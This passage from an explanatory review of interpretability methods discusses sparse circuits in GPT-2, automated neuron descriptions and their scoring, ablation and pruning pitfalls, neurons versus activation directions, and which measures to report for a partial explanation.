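Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early dense language model. At nearly equal loss, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from two other ways of decomposing the model. Exact factorisations with dense A and B needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not merely from splitting the matrix.

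They then replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in the model, which left 26.77 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number. The errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values further lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained sparse with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text GPT-2 had already been trained on, while the sparse model used 2.9 billion. The sparse model is far denser than those of Gao and colleagues, so these results are weak evidence about their circuits. After further training, the factors also belong to a slightly different network from the one they were meant to explain.

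In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) sparsify existing models with up to 7 billion parameters by cutting the attention connections between positions to about 0.4%, without raising the original loss. Each position then draws on fewer earlier tokens, but the neurons keep all their weights.

### How much of each model has an explanation

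A circuit can be tiny because it explains one narrow behaviour. Gao and colleagues use 20 tasks, which cover a very small part of writing Python, and describe the circuits for three of them in detail. They give no figure for how much of a whole model they understand. Drori explains three circuits but shows that parts of these explanations don't hold in the full model.

For GPT-2, Yan and colleagues ranked 9,208 bottleneck units by their effect on a number-comparison task, then proposed meanings for six of the highest-ranked units. Four of the six seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They based each meaning on the unit's 20 strongest activations in a sample of 2,048 tokens, which is too little text to show what else the units respond to.

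Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's estimates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the only ones here that come from sampling a model's weights without first choosing a task. The estimates cover *when* a weight matters, and only in the layers that contain the neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also write that most of the parameters in sparse models have explanations, but this counts weights that are zero as explained. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, that share would be at least 99% even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

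## How can a neuron's stated role be checked?

A stated role is a claim about the network, so it should predict observations that weren't used to write it. An input role should predict the neuron's activation on new inputs. A class role should predict how changing the neuron affects the logits. If the role is supposed to hold for the task in general, not just for one trained network, a neuron with the same role should appear again after retraining from different random weights.

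Predicting a neuron's activations is a useful test of its stated role when the role is put into words, such as "not-a-4 detector", or when a deeper neuron is described from examples. The prediction is trivial for a first-layer neuron whose role is stated as a formula, since ReLU(2x1 − x2) gives h1 exactly.

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test for the neurons of GPT-2. Their method, simulation scoring, works as follows:

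1. GPT-4, a much larger language model, reads the five passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. Given only that description, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at every token of some new passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI's shorter account, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives results for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about 1 in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

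Even those scores may be too high. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether neurons activate on all the texts that fit their description and on no others. They found high error rates even for the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about.

The result of a check depends partly on which inputs are tested. Take h3 = ReLU(x1 − x3) in the toy network, with all inputs between 0 and 1 equally likely. Every input that pushes h3 above 0.8 has x1 above 0.8, so the description "x1 is above 0.8" will look flawless to someone who sees only the strongest activations. But only a tenth of the inputs with x1 above 0.8 push h3 that high, because x3 also has to be low. A correlation over all inputs is a fairer test, though not a strict one. The correlation between x1 alone and h3 is 0.61, even though h3 also depends on x3.

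Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a similar example. A neuron activates on pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

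If a neuron responds to pets, the pictures that activate it fit both "pet" and "animal", so looking only at those pictures can't separate the two descriptions. Looking only at the pictures that fit a description can't separate "pet" from "dog", because pictures of either activate the neuron. The overlap between the activating pictures and the fitting pictures, which network dissection also uses, picks out "pet" as the right description.

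Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on the scores themselves. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong ones. A usable score should drop in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed, among them correlation and overlap. Correlation no longer passed when half of the test inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, a common way to save computation. Adding wrong labels then lowered the score for only about 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% under even sampling. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automatic descriptions, likewise warns that simulation scoring favours descriptions that are too broad.

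### How much do the strongest activations matter?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs people usually look at. They set each neuron (here, one channel) of a dense ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss for every image in the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the image that activated it most.

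| Images included, strongest activation first | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 77.5% |

The top 15 images are worth looking at first, because an image among them matters roughly nine times as much as an average one. A description based only on these images still leaves more than 99% of the effect unexamined, because there are 50,000 images.

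Their remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w_1 × P(concept 1 is in the image) + w_2 × P(concept 2 is in the image) + …

The probabilities come from labels or from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. A fit with a strong L1 penalty selects candidate concepts, and a step-by-step search then keeps at most ten of them. Both steps use the neuron's whole range of activations, and the final scores come from images not used in the fit.

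One neuron in the last group of layers has an explanation that starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and it does activate most strongly on snow scenes. It also responds, more weakly, to dogs and similar animals, a second role not found with the older methods.

For ResNet-50, the SigLIP version reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best older method. Oikarinen and Weng also ran a harder test, in which they replaced the neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured the change in the network's loss. A score of 1 means the loss doesn't change for any image, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the neuron's average. Their best explanations scored 0.073 and the older ones at most 0.022. A description can therefore predict a neuron's activation fairly well and still be a very poor substitute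 for the neuron.

Predicting activations also can't show what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Telling these apart requires changing the neuron and looking at the output. When Huang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2's neurons, they found little or no sign that the neurons had the described effects, even for the most confident descriptions.

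### Ablation and redundant neurons

Ablation, the usual intervention, can miss a neuron that matters. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the logit of class A, and the rival class scores 1. A wins 4 to 1. If only one neuron is removed, A still wins 2 to 1, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, even though A loses 0 to 1 when both are removed.

Measuring logits instead of decisions is enough in this case, because removing either neuron lowers A's logit by 2. But if a later step caps the sum of the two neurons at 2, removing one of them leaves the logit unchanged. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that ablating most single neurons in image classifiers has little effect on accuracy. Redundancy is one reason not to conclude from this that most neurons are useless.

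*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes this kind of redundancy from backups, where a second component takes over only after the first is removed. Backups are easier to find because one can remove the known component and test the others again. When two components are active together and either would be enough, that starting point is missing, so one has to search through sets of components. A layer of 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million triples. In a sparse network, the drawing shortens this search considerably, since only neurons with a path to the same class can stand in for each other.

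Language models also compensate for ablations. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), when researchers remove an attention head, a few neurons in a later layer can account for most of that layer's compensation, while many others change slightly and their effects partly cancel out.

### Zero, the average or something else?

Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. It removes the component's information about the input, which is the effect the test is meant to measure. It can also give later layers false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 for half of all inputs and 2 for the other half, replacing its output with the average gives the next layer a 1, a value it never received in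 training.

They therefore search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

No replacement that ignores the input can do less expected damage than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from replacing the neuron's activation with zero or its average must therefore be spoofing.

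Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as average ablation. The components were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, so the figures for single neurons may be quite different.

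These numbers support using the average rather than zero as the replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that zero is too aggressive in transformers, where it led to larger circuits. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in their image classifiers. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron outputs zero for many ordinary inputs, so later layers were trained with those zeros, whereas a component of a transformer rarely outputs exactly zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two replacements as different doses of one intervention and measures how the effect changes with the dose. This takes little compute for a single neuron, and a class role that holds over a range of values is more convincing than one that depends on a single replacement.

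### Pruning can select the wrong neurons

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that another apparent test can go badly wrong. The test is to prune the network for one input, keep the smallest set of neurons that leaves the output unchanged, and call those neurons critical.

Pruning can put a neuron in the "critical" set even though it did nothing in the original network. Suppose the toy network has an extra second-layer neuron, g = ReLU(h1 − 3h3), that adds 0.5g to A. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), h1 is 2 and h3 is 1, so g is off and A is 5 as before. Pruning h3 takes 1 away from A, but it also raises g to 2, which adds 1 back. A is still 5, and the "critical" set now includes g.

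Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm to look for such solutions. It repeatedly removes the least important active neuron and leaves the inactive ones alone. When they ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of the kept neurons had been inactive in the original network. This is a worst case by design, so it shows what the criterion allows, not what usually happens. For distillation-guided routing, an existing method not designed to find such solutions, that share was still about 8% when the gates started fully open. When the gates started at random values, the neurons it kept differed more from the originally active ones.

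They recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the output in the unpruned network. Their contribution scores use a baseline of zero, which automatically excludes inactive neurons. This is slightly too strict, because the toy network predicts C for (0, 0, 0, 1) because its neurons are off. But a neuron that is off in the original network can only explain the output by being off, so a pruned network that switches it on misrepresents its role. Drori makes a closely related objection to the circuits of sparse language models.

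### Retraining from another random start

Checking whether a neuron's stated role holds in a second network requires first finding the matching neuron. It may be in a different position, since swapping h1 and h2 together with all their weights leaves the toy network's outputs unchanged. A reasonable procedure is to run both networks on the same inputs, pair each neuron in the first network with the neuron in the second whose activations correlate with it most, and then test the stated role on that second neuron.

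If no partner passes, the role can still be true of the original network, but the task doesn't require it. Similarly, another digit classifier might not have a constant logit for the digit 2. In Høyheim and colleagues' simulations with a linear rule, every run kept the same two features, which comes close to passing this test, but those networks had no hidden neurons left to compare.

For hidden units, the closest evidence comes from brains. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) analysed brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. Activity patterns across many measured points matched better between people than single points did. Each point combines the activity of many cells, so this is weak evidence about single neurons, but it raises the possibility that neurons are the wrong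 parts to describe.

### Are neurons the right parts?

The alternative to studying a single neuron is to study a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of neurons, such as h1 − h2. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) argue that neurons rarely activate alone, so studying them one by one can mislead. They found directions in the first two layers of an image classifier that match properties such as the angle of an edge, although they had to judge the matches by eye.

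Klindt and colleagues compared individual neurons with directions in a layer of 256 neurons from a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted the layer's responses to images into 256 clusters and treated each cluster centre as a direction. They then scored each neuron and direction by how similar the five images with the strongest response look to one another. Directions scored higher than neurons and were also more predictable on images with weaker responses. Adding two neurons together usually gave a less interpretable result than the better neuron alone, but a good fraction of the pairs improved on it.

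Directions also had an advantage over neurons in untrained networks. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so at least some of the advantage must come from the images and the clustering. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) has a similar weakness. It splits the images that activate a neuron into clusters and reports that a direction for each cluster fits that cluster's images much better than the neuron does, but this is expected because the direction was chosen for those images.

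In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), sparse autoencoder features from language models score about 0.7 for interpretability, while highly activated neurons score below 0.4. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also finds such features easier to interpret than neurons, even after setting all but the most active neurons to zero.

I think this case is fairly strong for dense networks. It is weaker for sparse networks, because their weights are sparse only between individual neurons. A direction that mixes 50 neurons with ten incoming weights each can depend on 500 connections, so it no longer has the short list of inputs that made the network readable. ReLU also acts on each neuron separately, so the switching on and off happens at individual neurons.

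### Pruning for one input

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) take a different approach in *SPADE*. They still explain individual neurons, but limit each explanation to a single image. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things, but only one may matter for a given image, and pruning the network for that image might remove the connections behind the neuron's other responses.

SPADE makes a batch of altered copies of the image, with random crops, masks and colour changes, and runs them through the network. For each layer, it then looks for sparse weights W̃ that minimise

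‖W̃X − Y‖²

where X is the layer's original input for the batch and Y its original output. Any method for drawing or describing neurons can then run on the pruned copy, while the original network stays as it was. Because SPADE has to match every layer and not only the final output, it should be harder for inactive neurons to slip in as they did for Khakzar and colleagues, though this is an inference from the formula and not a measurement.

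In a small demonstration, a network learned to recognise points inside either a large circle or a small one. Searching for the input that most activates the output neuron always led to the large circle. After the network was pruned for a point in the small circle, the same search led to the small circle. In another test, an image classifier had wrongly labelled two photographs "lighter". The picture generated for that class's neuron without pruning explained neither mistake, but the pictures generated after pruning for each photograph showed a match head for one and a flame for the other.

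Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also tested this with 24 volunteers and 100 misclassified images. The volunteers saw a picture of what activates a class neuron and chose which of two image regions the neuron responded to. Their choices matched a heat map of the original network in 69.8% of tasks with SPADE and 56.7% without it. Much of the gain came from fewer volunteers giving up without choosing a region. Among those who chose one, agreement was 79.9% with SPADE and 73.6% without it.

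The study examined output neurons, so it doesn't show that hidden neurons become equally readable. To explain their results, the researchers conjecture that pruning separates a neuron's several meanings. The stated role also holds only for one image and its near copies. "Responds to flames in this photograph" may be correct and useful for finding out what went wrong, but it doesn't describe what the neuron does in general.

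### What to report

A partial explanation should come with at least the share of neurons that have a checked role, the share of the network's behaviour that those roles reproduce, and the inputs used for the test. Any one of these can be misleading alone. Suppose h1 and h2 have roles but h3 doesn't, and h3 is replaced with its average of 1/6. The reduced toy network still classifies (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) correctly, so two thirds of the neurons reproduce every decision tested. But for (0.35, 0.55, 0, 0), the full network predicts A by 0.65 to 0.5, while the reduced one predicts C.

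The share of behaviour also depends on what replaces the explained neurons. Leaving their real activations in place only tests whether someone picked the right neurons. To test the roles, their predictions have to replace the activations, as in Oikarinen and Weng's harder test, but for all the explained neurons at once:

share reproduced = 1 − (loss with roles − loss of full network) / (loss with all neurons averaged − loss of full network)

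Suppose the full network has a loss of 2.0, and replacing every neuron's activation with its average raises the loss to 5.0. If using the stated roles gives a loss of 2.6, the roles recover 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 80%, of the difference. Neurons without a stated role stay at their average activations, so their normal activity can't improve the score.

Anyone reporting a check should state how many inputs were used, where they came from, and whether they were also used to write the roles. They should also state whether the inputs were sampled at random or chosen because they activated the neuron most strongly. OpenAI's count of 1,000 well-described neurons, for example, is based mostly on their strongest activations, and it can't be converted into a share of GPT-2's behavior.
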